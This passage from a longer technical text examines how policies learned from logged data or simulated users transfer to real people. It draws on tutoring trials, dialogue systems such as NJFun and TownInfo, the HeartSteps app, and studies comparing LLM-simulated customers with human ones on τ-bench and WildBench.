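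Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models avoided the curse because the models pull extreme predictions towards the average. A model that does this may find a good assignment and still underestimate its benefit. In the two-city example, similar shrinkage produced an estimated gain where there was none, because it made an effect that was the same in both cities seem to differ between them. Shrinkage can therefore bias the estimate in either direction, and real outcomes are needed to tell which.

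### Tuning on the held-out log

Even an unbiased estimate on held-out data becomes biased if a designer uses it many times to choose between policies. Most learning algorithms have *hyperparameters*, settings that the designer must choose, such as how strongly to penalise complicated models. Designers commonly train a policy with each setting and keep the policy with the best estimated value on the held-out log. Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, tested this procedure on synthetic data, where they could calculate each policy's true value.

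The experiment used 1,000 logged decisions for training and 1,000 for validation, with ten possible actions. A search program tried 1,000 settings and scored each resulting policy by importance weighting. The best estimated value kept rising during the search. When the logging policy was moderately good, the true value of the selected policy barely changed. When the logging policy was close to the best possible, the search ended with a policy clearly worse than the one it started from, although the estimate showed a large improvement. Choosing settings at random did less damage in that case because it was worse at finding overestimated policies.

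The gain is hard to estimate when the logging policy is already good, because such a policy rarely tries actions other than the ones it prefers. In this experiment, if one action succeeded 90 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, the near-optimal logging policy chose the better one about 22,000 times as often. Suppose a logged action had a probability of 1 in 1,000 and happened to succeed. Its weight is 1,000, so in a log of 1,000 decisions this one success adds 100 percentage points to the estimated success rate of any policy that would choose the action. A search over 1,000 settings is likely to find a policy whose estimate is raised by a few such chance successes.

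The designer can estimate the selected policy's performance without selection bias by reserving part of the log as a separate test set, used for neither training nor tuning. This reveals overfitting but does not prevent it, and it leaves less data for training and tuning.

### Choosing policies cautiously

A different approach is to choose the policy with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate. Saito and Nomura subtract a multiple of the standard error from each estimate to get a lower bound that the true value should exceed with 90 per cent probability. Suppose policy X has an estimated completion rate of 80 per cent with a standard error of 9.1 points, and policy Y has 75 per cent with a standard error of 3 points. The lower bounds are about 68 and 71 per cent, so the method picks Y. The method usually rejects a policy whose estimate depends on a few heavily weighted calls,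 because its standard error is large.

The second change keeps the new policy close to the logging policy by mixing the two. The logging policy's share grows if it keeps beating the candidates in statistical tests. With a near-optimal logging policy, the lower bound improved the final true value by 1.6 per cent, while the mixing improved it by 23.6 per cent. With a poor logging policy, the mixing slows the search, because it takes time to find out that little in that policy is worth imitating.

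The lower bound relies on the average weighted reward being roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when a few weights are very large. Bounds without this assumption exist, but Saito and Nomura consider them too conservative to be useful. Bastani and colleagues point to related methods that search for policies likely to show a statistically significant improvement on held-out data, or that restrict the search to simpler policies. For refugee placement, *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* describes how to adjust a model's predictions so that the resulting assignment is less likely to do harm than the one based on the original predictions. Its experiments use simulated resettlement and synthetic refugee data.

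The 90 per cent guarantee applies to a policy fixed in advance. If a designer instead chooses the policy with the highest of 1,000 lower bounds, that bound may be high partly by chance. A designer who wants to publish the bound should recalculate it on calls that were not used to choose the policy.

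## Trials of learned policies with new students, patients and callers

Researchers have to try a policy on new people to learn how it performs outside the training population. Education has produced many of these trials. Teaching software makes many small choices, such as which problem to set next, and a test at the end provides a natural reward.

### How often learned teaching policies win

By December 2018, researchers had run at least 41 controlled trials that compared a policy learned from student data with another way of choosing the next activity. The outcome was usually a test score or the time students took to master the material.

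| Result | Trials |
|---|---|
| A learned policy significantly beat every baseline on some outcome | 21 |
| A learned policy helped only lower-performing students | 4 |
| A learned policy beat some baselines but not all | 4 |
| No significant difference | 10 |
| A baseline significantly beat a learned policy | 1 |

The rows add up to 40 because of a small inconsistency in the published tally, but about half of the trials were clear wins on either total. The criterion for the first row is also fairly generous, since a trial needed only one successful policy and one successful outcome to count. In the only trial that the learned policy lost, the winning baseline was also adaptive. It used a newer model of memory than the learned policy did, with settings the researchers chose by hand.

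Success depended heavily on what the policy had to choose. In 14 trials, the policy scheduled separate items such as foreign words, and it succeeded in 11. Learning the Spanish for "chair" hardly affects learning the Spanish for "table", so the policy mainly has to predict when a student will forget each word. Psychologists have studied forgetting for more than a century and have good models of it. Two of the three failures used a model without forgetting, which gives a policy no reason to return to a word after a gap.

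In another ten trials, the content was fixed and the policy chose the type of activity, such as whether to show a worked example or set a problem. Four were clear wins, and four more showed a benefit only for lower-performing students. No trial produced a clear win when the policy had to order topics that build on one another, as in school mathematics. Only 3 of the 15 trials in ordinary classrooms were clear wins, perhaps because the students were learning the same material elsewhere.

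The choice of baseline mattered too. Some trials compared the learned policy only with a random order or with other learned policies that had no record of success. Counting benefits for lower-performing students as positive results, the trials divide like this:

| Comparison | Trials | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Only random order or unproven learned policies | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| At least one stronger baseline | 18 | 7 (39%) |

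This breakdown has 24 positive trials, while the first table implies 25, but the difference is too small to affect the contrast. Random order is not always a weak baseline, because it spaces vocabulary fairly evenly, and randomly mixing worked examples and problems is a reasonable way to teach. Still, if we know only that a learned policy beat random order, we should expect a smaller gain over a good existing course, and possibly none.

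### A fractions tutor that failed twice

One team tried to use a learned policy to order the activities in a fractions tutor for American fourth- and fifth-graders. At each step the policy could choose from 155 activities, including problems, groups of problems and videos. The training log came from more than 1,000 students. Each student's first 26 activities followed a rough order of prerequisites, with random choices where several were possible. Later activities were chosen at random from the other 130.

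The first trial compared five policies on more than 300 new students and found no significant differences in their post-test scores. The team had predicted the results with a single model of student learning, which overestimated how well the adaptive policy would do. The simulation also assumed that every student would complete 40 problems. In the trial, students on the simplest policy averaged about 48, while those on each of the other policies averaged 28 or fewer. The simplest policy gave only one kind of practice problem, which tended to be quick. A policy that chose better problems could therefore lose its advantage because students completed fewer of them.

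This failure led to the method in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), which aims to estimate, before a trial, whether a new teaching policy will improve learning. The researchers fit several plausible models of student learning to the logs, simulate every candidate policy under each model, and look for a policy that does well under most of them. A policy that does well only because of a quirk in one model should do badly under the others.

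For the second trial, the team chose a policy that set the quickest problems first and skipped any problem whose skills the student had probably mastered already. The baseline was the simplest policy from the first trial, which cycled through three topics and picked problems at random within each. The models predicted that students on the new policy would score between 0.31 and 2.23 points higher than those on the baseline on a 16-point test, and most predicted a difference of at least one point. Among the 220 new students in the trial, those on the new policy averaged 7.97 on the post-test and those on the baseline averaged 8.12. Scores improved slightly more from the pre-test with the new policy, by 1.55 points against 1.32, but the difference was not significant.

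The team found a likely cause in the logged times. Students in the earlier studies had typically reached the "quick" problems after a lot of practice on other problems. When the new policy set the same problems at the start, students took much longer on them. Every model used times from the old logs without accounting for problem order, so agreement between the models could not reveal this error. The new students also came from a different population, and in a later analysis the predicted advantage was much smaller for students from one school district.

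### An educational game and a physics tutor

A trial with Refraction, an online game that also teaches fractions, had a much better result. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, learned a policy for choosing which concepts a player meets next. The reward was essentially the number of levels a player completed. The team compressed the thousands of features logged for each player to two, and used importance weighting to choose between candidate policies.

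They then gave the best policies to 2,000 new students. The learned adaptive policy did significantly better than both a random order and an order designed by an expert, and raised the reward by 32 per cent. This is strong evidence that a learned policy can transfer to new people, because the trial was large and the expert's order was a strong baseline. But the reward measured progress through a game, so the result does not show that the students learned more about fractions.

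*Do Micro-Level Tutorial Decisions Matter* (Chi, 2009) applied reinforcement learning to the choices made by a physics tutor that teaches through conversation. At each step of a problem, the tutor can either tell the student the answer or ask for it, and then decide whether to ask for a justification. In a related trial that Chi's team published in 2010, the learned policy did not significantly outperform its baseline, and the prediction, made with a single model, was again too optimistic.

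*An evaluation of pedagogical tutorial tactics for a natural language tutoring system* describes two sets of policies learned from the same kind of log, one intended to increase learning and the other to reduce it. Comparing them is a sensible way to find out whether the tutor's small decisions matter when every student covers the same content, but it can't show whether the better set would improve on a normal tutor. If the better set raised scores by 2 points over normal teaching and the other lowered them by 8 (invented figures), the trial would measure a difference of 10 points.

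### A telephone policy learned from flight bookings

The TownInfo trial by Lemon and colleagues also moved a policy to a new task. They had learned the policy from COMMUNICATOR, a collection of conversations with several flight-booking systems, and TownInfo helped people find hotels, bars and restaurants. They matched the items a flight-booking system needed to obtain with those TownInfo needed. When the policy chose to ask for the destination city, for example, TownInfo asked what type of food the caller wanted. They matched departure date to the price of the food and departure time to the restaurant's location.

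The learning algorithm gave 100 points for a completed task and deducted one for each system turn. With simulated callers, the policy had earned 37 per cent more reward than the best of the original flight-booking systems. The new trial had 18 people and 180 conversations, split between the learned policy and a hand-coded one:

| Measure | Hand-coded policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that users believed they had completed | 67.6% | 81.8% |
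| System turns per conversation | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| Average reward | 60.5 | 74.9 |
| User preference, out of 5 | 2.75 | 2.67 |

The first three differences were statistically significant. The p-value for completion was just under 0.03, about what a test that assumes all 180 conversations are independent would give. Because everyone tried both policies, that assumption overstates the evidence only if the learned policy helped some people much more than others.

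The reported average rewards do not match the table's other figures. With 100 points for completion and one point off per turn, the first two rows give averages of 52.7 and 70.2, a gain of 17.5, whereas Lemon and colleagues report a gain of 14.4. The learned policy scores higher either way. Lemon and colleagues also report the gain as an increase of 23.8 per cent, but that percentage depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which is arbitrary. If every conversation had started with 20 extra points, the same gain would be an increase of 18 per cent.

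The learned policy was better in both the simulation and the trial. But the two used different tasks and different opponents, so the simulation's 37 per cent should not be read as a prediction of the size of the trial's gain, which was 23.8 per cent.

The learned policy saved time partly by skipping questions that caused trouble, whereas the hand-coded policy kept returning to them. Skipping did little harm in TownInfo because the database held only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants, so at worst the user saw all six entries in a category. In a city with 600 restaurants, skipping questions could leave users with an unmanageable list. Lemon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a designer could add the skipping rule to a hand-coded policy. The trial therefore suggests that the system learned a useful rule, but a hand-coded policy with that rule might have closed much of the gap.

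### Testing whether an app has personalised its advice

The policies so far were fixed before the trial began, but those in health apps often continue to learn during the trial, separately for each user. HeartSteps, an app for people with stage 1 hypertension, decided five times a day whether to send a suggestion to be active. The reward was the logarithm of the user's step count in the next 30 minutes. The app began with estimates from a pilot study and sent suggestions with a fixed probability for a week. It then used a form of *Thompson sampling*, which chooses each action with the current estimated probability that it is the better one. HeartSteps kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 20 and 80 per cent, so it never stopped exploring.

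After such a trial, researchers can plot the app's daily forecast of how much a suggestion would help each user. For some users the forecast stays above zero for weeks, which can happen because they respond well to suggestions or by chance. Consecutive forecasts use nearly all the same data, so if a user happens to walk more after a few early suggestions, the forecast can stay positive for a long time even if the suggestions had no effect. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, developed a test for this possibility and applied it to the first 90 days of data from 91 HeartSteps users.

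The test compares the real trial with simulated repetitions in which suggestions have no effect. For each user, Ghosh and colleagues fitted a model of step counts to the data and set the effect of a suggestion to zero, keeping the user's recorded circumstances and the unexplained variation in step count. They reran the learning algorithm from the same starting estimates, with new random choices about when to send suggestions. Repeating this 500 times for each user showed how often apparently consistent forecasts arise by chance.

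A user counted as "interesting" if the forecast was positive at least 90 per cent or at most 10 per cent of the time. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 qualified. About a fifth of the simulated trials had a more extreme count, so 18 was not unusual.

Chance explains the total of 18 users, but not how they split between positive and negative forecasts. Seventeen had consistently positive forecasts and one had consistently negative forecasts. None of the 500 simulated trials had as many as 17 positive users, and all of them had more than one negative user. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that the app may well have learned that suggestions helped many people. But that alone is a weak argument for personalisation, because a rule that always sends a suggestion would suit those 17 people just as well.

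A better argument would be that the app learned when to send suggestions. The designers had expected three features of a user's situation to matter. To test each one, Ghosh and colleagues removed only that feature's influence on the effect of a suggestion and repeated the simulations. They now counted a user as interesting if the same value of the feature gave the higher forecast at least 90 per cent of the time.

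| Feature | Interesting users in the trial | Comparison with the simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Whether recent step counts at that time of day were unusually variable | 39 of 60 | More than in any |
| Whether the user was away from home and work | 7 of 12 | More than in any |
| How much the user engaged with the app | 4 of 43 | Fewer than chance tended to produce |

The first two results suggest that the app adapted to real differences. For most of the interesting users in the first row, it forecast a larger benefit when their recent activity had been steady. In the third result, all four users who looked interesting on engagement could have done so by chance, which gives the designers a reason to redefine that feature or drop it.

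The simulations use the app's simple model of step counts and assume that it is correct. They also hold most of a user's circumstances fixed, although a suggestion could change where someone goes or how active they are later. More importantly for transfer, the test treats the 91 users as fixed, so it covers only what would happen if the same people repeated the trial with different random choices by the app. Ghosh and colleagues propose resampling the users as well to draw conclusions about a wider population. Even then, the test would not measure how much more people walked than they would have with a fixed schedule of suggestions.

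### What separates the successes from the failures

A small state space seems to help, but the number of possible states is a poor predictor of success by itself. TownInfo's policy was learned in a very large state space and still outperformed the policy it was compared with. Its algorithm estimated values with a linear function, so experience in one state also informed its estimates for similar states. Mandel and colleagues reduced thousands of features to two, and NJFun had only 84 combinations of state and action to evaluate. In vocabulary teaching, assuming that words are independent lets a model learn about each word separately. All of these policies had far fewer things to learn than there were possible interactions.

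The problem was much harder for the fractions tutor. If each of its first 1,000 students completed 30 activities, the log would contain 30,000 activities, or nearly 200 for each of the 155 available. That might be enough to estimate how difficult each activity is. But there are 23,870 ordered pairs of different activities, so the average pair would occur consecutively only about once. The log would therefore contain very little direct evidence on whether one activity prepares students for another, which is the information needed to order topics. The designers must supply the missing information through a model, and the policy then depends on that model's assumptions.

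The value of more exploratory data therefore depends mainly on the number of choices to compare. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) used data from a million students to choose the help that an online tutor gives after a wrong answer. It assessed 43,000 hints and other forms of help, but each belongs to a particular question, so the system can compare the few options for that question without planning a whole course. The assessment used estimates from logs, so it is not itself a trial with new students.

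Beating a strong baseline is harder but more informative. Refraction's policy beat an expert's order, and TownInfo's beat a hand-coded policy that was reasonable for its time. In the fractions tutor, a simple sequence of quick practice problems matched the learned policy.

These explanations overlap too much for the existing trials to separate them. Vocabulary trials typically had independent items, a good theory of memory and students who were new to the material. Many also lasted a single session, so the students had little chance to learn the words elsewhere. Trials on ordering school mathematics usually had none of these advantages. The evidence supports combining these conditions, but it can't show how much worse a learned policy would do if only one were missing.

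### Unpublished trials and policies that nobody tested

Published trials may make learned policies look better than they are, because successful trials are easier to publish. The fractions team hesitated to report its own failures because it doubted that results from one tutor would interest other researchers. The 41 education trials were found by following references between papers, which can miss work that nobody cites. However, ten of the 41 reported no significant difference, so researchers do publish some failures.

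Selective publication is unlikely to account for all the wins. If learned policies made no difference, about one trial in 40 would show a significant advantage by chance, so it would take around 840 trials to produce 21 such results. Many trials tested several policies or measured several outcomes, which gave them more chances of a lucky result. If each trial made four independent comparisons, about one in ten would succeed by chance, but 21 successes would still take around 220 trials. It is hard to believe that researchers ran that many and published so few.

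The size of the reported gains is more doubtful. Many of the positive education trials found effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for teaching. In a trial with 20 students in each group, a difference must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant at the usual threshold. If the true effect were 0.3, every significant result in favour of the learned policy would be more than twice the true effect. Averaging only the published successes would therefore overstate the gain, repeating the winner's curse across trials.

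Many learned policies never reach a trial. Besides the 34 papers that reported the 41 education trials, at least 19 described policies that were learned from existing data but not tested on students, and at least 23 more used only simulated data. Dialogue research was similar. Frampton and Lemon list ten lines of research from 1997 to 2008, and according to their table, only four included tests with real users. Two of those four compared the learned policy with a hand-coded one, and both came from groups that included Frampton or Lemon. The success rate among tested policies is therefore weak evidence about the untested ones, especially if researchers chose to test the policies they already expected to work.

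## Users who differ from those in the training data

All of NJFun's callers worked for AT&T. A public line would have served other people, and a policy that worked well for AT&T staff might have worked less well for them. In the railway sum, this risk is the term A − B, the change in average reward due to a change of users.

Two different things can cause such a change. The mix of users may shift, for example towards people ringing for the first time, while each kind of user behaves as before. Or users of the same kind may start to behave differently, for example by speaking in longer sentences because they have got used to voice assistants. If p(g) is the share of calls from group g and V(g) is the policy's average reward in those calls, the overall average is:

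V = Σ p(g) × V(g)

A shift in the mix of users changes the values of p, and a shift in their behaviour changes the values of V. In their 2006 survey, Schatzmann and colleagues use the term *concept drift* for changes in users while they are using a system, such as when an airline customer wants a window seat but drops the request because a much cheaper flight has only aisle seats left.

Neither kind of shift necessarily changes the gain. If the public were harder for the system to understand than AT&T staff, and every policy's completion rate fell by 10 percentage points as a result, the learned policy's advantage would stay the same. The gain changes only if the learned policy helps some users more than others, and NJFun's results suggest that it did.

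### First calls and later calls

In the subgroup results, NJFun's completion rate rose by 23 points (from 46 to 69 per cent) on the last four tasks. It fell by 11 points (from 66 to 55) on each caller's first two, though the fall was not statistically significant. Let w be the share of calls that are someone's first or second. Then, in percentage points:

gain = w × (−11) + (1 − w) × 23 = 23 − 34w

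In the trial, people made two early calls and four later ones, so w was one third. The formula gives a gain of 11.7 points, which matches the overall rise of about 12. The gain disappears when w reaches 23/34, or about 68 per cent. On a real telephone line, w would depend on how often people ring back:

| Calls each person makes | Share that are first or second calls | Gain in completion rate |
|---|---|---|
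| 2 | 100% | −11 points |
| 3 | 67% | +0.3 points |
| 4 | 50% | +6 points |
| 6 (as in the trial) | 33% | +11.7 points |
| 12 | 17% | +17.3 points |

Based on these figures, the learned policy would suit regular callers but would be the wrong choice for a line that tourists call once or twice. Singh and colleagues accept that a system used mainly by novices might need retraining.

The figures are very uncertain, however, because the test included only about 41 early calls. Treating calls as independent gives a rough 95 per cent interval of −29 to +7 points for the change on the first two tasks. If the true change were zero, no mix of callers could eliminate the gain, but if it were −29 points, the gain would disappear once 44 per cent of calls were early ones.

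Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the differences in the table may not be due to experience. With the exploratory policy, completion was 20 points lower on the later tasks than on the first two. Practice should have raised completion, so the later tasks were probably harder, or at least harder with random prompts. If the learned policy mainly helped with difficult topics or place names, then w should be the share of calls about easy topics, regardless of how often people call.

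### Reweighting for a known mix

A designer who knows the new mix can correct for it without another trial. The formula for V already shows how: keep each group's average and replace the old shares with the new ones. The same calculation can be done call by call:

V(new) = (1/n) Σ [p(new) / p(old)] × r

Here r is the reward in each of n logged calls, and the fraction is the new share of that caller's group divided by its old share. This is the importance weighting used in off-policy evaluation, applied to groups of people instead of actions.

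Suppose 80 per cent of calls to a new line will be first or second calls. Each of these early calls in the NJFun data gets a weight of 0.80/0.33, or 2.4, and each later call gets 0.20/0.67, or 0.3. The learned policy's completion rate becomes 57.8 per cent and the exploratory policy's becomes 62 per cent, so the gain turns into a loss of about 4 points. The estimate is also less precise, because it depends mostly on the early calls. The test's 124 calls provide about as much information as 63 equally weighted calls.

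The method assumes that the log contains every group that matters. If no one in the log called from a noisy street, there would be no such calls to weight more heavily. The designer must also have recorded the characteristic that changed. Two phone lines could have the same share of first-time callers but different levels of background noise, and weights based on callers' experience would not correct for the difference in noise.

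A change in behaviour within a group is a more serious problem, because it alters V itself. NJFun's callers always asked for a particular activity, town and time of day. Members of the public with half-formed plans might ask for "something to do with the kids", and reweighting the trial calls would not show how well NJFun handles such requests.

Groups can differ greatly even when everyone has the same instructions. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked people in four countries to play customers in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent, built on the language model GPT-4o, could look up and change orders in a shop's database, and a program checked whether the database ended up in the right state. Each person did four of 18 tasks in a random order.

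In the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The design can't separate dialect from race, because the two groups differed in both. The agent chose the right action but filled in the wrong details in 39.0 per cent of tasks with the Black participants and 25.2 per cent with the white participants.

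The overall American success rate was 45.2 per cent, but this came from two groups of roughly equal size. For a shop where nine customers in ten belonged to the first group, reweighting would give 49.5 per cent. That figure would be misleading for older Black customers, because the success rate among Black participants aged 55 and over was only 33.4 per cent, although there were just 22 of them. Differences between young participants in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller, and none were significant.

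These are differences in one fixed agent's success across groups of users. To find out whether an improvement to the agent would help every group, the researchers would have to test the old and new versions with each group.

### How many different users a policy needs to meet

A policy may also fail with new users because it was trained on too few different people. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019) studied the equivalent problem in video games. It used CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels, so the researchers could train an agent on any number of levels and test it on new ones. Agents trained on a small set of levels did well on that set and much worse on new levels. The gap narrowed as the number of training levels grew, but closing it took a surprisingly large number.

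A caller to a telephone line is the counterpart of a level, so the number of different people matters more than the number of calls. A type of caller who makes up 2 per cent of the public has about a one in three chance of being absent from a random group of 54. The designers would need 149 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such caller, and one would still be too few to learn a policy from.

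Researchers can generate as many different simulated users as they like by having one language model play the user while another learns to be the assistant. Recent evidence is mostly about what kind of variety helps, and less about how much is needed. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users and kept everything else the same. After each conversation of up to five exchanges, two other language models scored the assistant's work, and the average score was the reward.

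They then tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply. Each conversation has a checklist of about 11 requirements. The win rate is the share of conversations in which the trained assistant met more requirements than the untrained one, with an allowance for ties.

| Simulated user during training | Win rate against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
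|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Language model told to play a user | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| The same, starting from a real person's first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Language model given random personas, such as an impatient user | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Language model fine-tuned on real people's messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Inventing a variety of personas helped, but hardly more than starting from real first messages. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with personas won 51.0 per cent of the time, plus or minus 2.8 points. Copying how people write made a bigger difference. When the simulated user was fine-tuned on people's messages, using a larger model raised the win rate from 67.9 per cent for the smallest version to 75.0 per cent for the largest. Using a larger model to play personas had little effect.

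The table may make the fine-tuned simulator look somewhat better than it is. Its training messages and the WildBench conversations both come from WildChat, although the benchmark's conversations were kept out of training. The assistant in the last row was therefore trained with simulated users much like the ones in the test.

### Policies that exploit a simulator

Training on simulated users is an extreme case of population shift, because the training population contains no people. Dialogue researchers accepted this to get more training dialogues. NJFun learned from 311 calls, whereas a simulator can supply 100,000 overnight and lets the policy try actions that no recorded system took.

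In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues built three user simulators from the same 697 recorded conversations with flight-booking systems. The simplest, the Bigram model, chose each reply according to how often users had given it after the system's last action. The Levin model allowed only sensible pairs of question and answer. The Pietquin model added a simple goal and memory, so that the simulated traveller would not ask for Boston and later confirm Chicago. They trained a policy with each simulator, using a reward of 20 points for a completed booking minus one point for every system action.

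At the time, researchers usually tested a policy on the simulator that had trained it, and all three policies looked excellent on that test. On a scale that gave points for each item obtained and confirmed, the Bigram policy scored 129.9, compared with 108.2 for the best of four hand-designed systems. That comparison was already doubtful, because the hand-designed systems had been tested with people. When the Bigram policy was tested on the Pietquin simulator, its score dropped to 62.9.

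The cause was how the Bigram model had learned to respond to implicit confirmations. In the recordings, an implicit confirmation could come with a new question, as in "And on what date do you want to go to New York?", and the user replied. The Bigram model learned from this that a reply tends to follow an implicit confirmation. It couldn't learn that a confirmation without a question might get no reply. The policy therefore spent many turns on confirmations alone, and the Bigram simulator kept answering. The Pietquin simulator often didn't answer, so the policy wasted many turns and lost a point for each.

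The policies trained with the two better simulators also did well on the Bigram simulator. This asymmetry is encouraging because it suggests that a policy trained with a realistic simulated user can transfer to a cruder one. However, testing on a single simulator can hide differences between policies. All three policies scored about the same on the Bigram simulator, so a designer who tested only there would have seen no reason to prefer either of the two trained with better simulators.

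Testing a policy on a second simulator exposes a flaw in the first only if the second doesn't share it. In a study by Schatzmann and colleagues, all three learned policies opened by asking for the origin, destination, date and time in a single turn. On average they requested over 90 per cent of the missing items at each step, compared with 24 to 43 per cent for the hand-designed systems. None of the simulators allowed for people who lose track of a long question, or for a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with a long answer. Schatzmann and colleagues expected such policies to do much worse with real users, but did not test this.

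Schatzmann and colleagues partly checked their results against real conversations by measuring how closely each recorded conversation followed a learned policy and whether the closer ones had scored higher. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for Levin and 0.16 for Bigram, the same order as in their simulator results. They describe 0.16 as not statistically significant because it is below 0.195, but that threshold would suit about 100 conversations. For the 643 they used, it would be nearer 0.08 if the conversations were independent. The correlations are still weak evidence, because a cooperative caller on a clear line makes it easier for any system both to follow an efficient path and to finish the booking. This would produce a correlation even if the policy were no better than the alternatives.

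### Language models in the role of customer

Today's simulated users are usually large language models, which write fluent messages and can keep to a goal, but they still make the agent's job easier than people do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators do the same 165 τ-bench tasks with the same agent, built on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable one.

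Because the agent, the tasks and the scoring were the same, the difference of up to 14 points comes from the users, apart from sampling error. (The 77.8 is the highest of many results, so the winner's curse probably raised it slightly.) The messages show where the difference might come from. The table gives the share of user turns with each feature when GPT-4o played the customer:

| Feature of the user's turn | People | GPT-4o |
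|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switches to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give names, order numbers and dates at the start, while real customers often left them out until asked. An agent trained with such simulated customers would get little practice at asking for missing details or calming annoyed customers. The word counts are crude because they come from dictionaries and pattern matching, but the differences are large.

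A simulator can match the average success rate with real users and still be a poor substitute for them. Seshadri and colleagues chose their 18 tasks so that the agent's success rate with a simulated customer was 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent, with three tasks at each level. The simulated average is therefore 50 per cent, almost the same as the 50.6 per cent for speakers of Standard American English. These averages agree only because errors at different levels cancel out. At each level, the simulated and human rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for this group and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

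Some of this disagreement may be an artefact, because Seshadri and colleagues used the same five simulated runs of each task both to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. If the agent would succeed on a task 30 per cent of the time in the long run, it has about a one in six chance of failing all five runs. The task would then be recorded as 0 per cent, and any later test, with people or with the same simulator, would probably give a higher figure. American participants succeeded on 30.8 per cent of the tasks in the 0 per cent group. New simulated runs of the 18 tasks would show how much of the gap is due to the users.

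Simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the simulated failures and 24.5 per cent of the human ones. In the human conversations, the user usually caused the failure, for instance through a misunderstanding or by leaving out part of the task. Reinforcement learning on the simulated failures would mostly correct the agent's execution mistakes and do less to help it recover from a confused customer.

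Telling the simulator to act more like a person can make these problems worse. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini, using a prompt based on their own findings. Some features of the simulator's messages moved closer to the human ones, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the average gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues got better results with a narrower instruction to be less polite, which reduced the gap for the groups that the simulator had represented worst.

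### Trained on simulated users, tested on people

The comparisons on τ-bench show that an agent's score depends on who its customers are, but none of those experiments involved training the agent on simulated customers. Suh and colleagues trained their assistants on simulated users and then tested them with 283 people, who talked to the assistants and chose between them in pairs. A win rate of 50 per cent therefore means no difference.

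| Comparison | Win rate with people |
|---|---|
| Trained with a role-playing model, against untrained | 50.6% ± 4.2 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% ± 3.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with a role-playing model | 57.3% ± 3.8 |

The assistant in the first row had learned to earn more reward from its simulated partner, but people did not detectably prefer it to the untrained version. A small advantage is still possible, since the interval extends to almost 55 per cent. People did notice an improvement in the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. On WildBench, that assistant won 68.4 per cent of comparisons with the untrained one, so its lead over an even split was more than twice as large there as with people. WildBench uses a checklist, while people gave a preference, which may account for part of that difference.

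Suh and colleagues also swapped the simulators and found the same asymmetry as in the flight-booking experiments two decades earlier. Assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse when tested with the fine-tuned simulator, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did well with role-playing models it had not encountered before. In this case, the swap led to the same conclusion as the human trial, at much lower cost.

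The benefit of training with a realistic simulated user depended on the task. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the creative writing requirements than the one trained with a basic role-playing model. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics or programming. An unrealistic user does less harm in mathematics because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who asked.

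These results come from one trained assistant per simulator, so the intervals would not include variation between training runs. The main comparisons also used a small assistant, with 3 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning on people's messages also doesn't guarantee a good simulator. Zhou and colleagues tested four models specialised in imitating users or human behaviour, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2 for similarity, while the best general-purpose model scored 76.0. One of the four, UserLM-8B, had the same kind of training as Suh and colleagues' simulator, yet it sometimes began a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with all four than with human users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following detailed task instructions. The two results are compatible because a τ-bench customer has to keep to a long brief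 with order numbers and conditions, whereas a user in an open-ended chat needs only a general aim, so a natural manner may matter more than accuracy in such a chat.

Other researchers are trying to improve a simulator's feedback as well as its messages. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) proposes a simulated user that assesses each of the assistant's replies in the first person. The paper trains one small assistant with this simulator and one with each of two alternatives, and a language-model judge grades all three against a checklist. The WildBench figures suggest that a lead on this kind of test may shrink when people do the judging.

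Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of the agents holds. They also advise keeping the human conversations used to improve a simulator separate from those used to check it. Otherwise, the check would have the same weakness as testing a policy on the log it was trained on.

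## Live tests of policies trained on user signals

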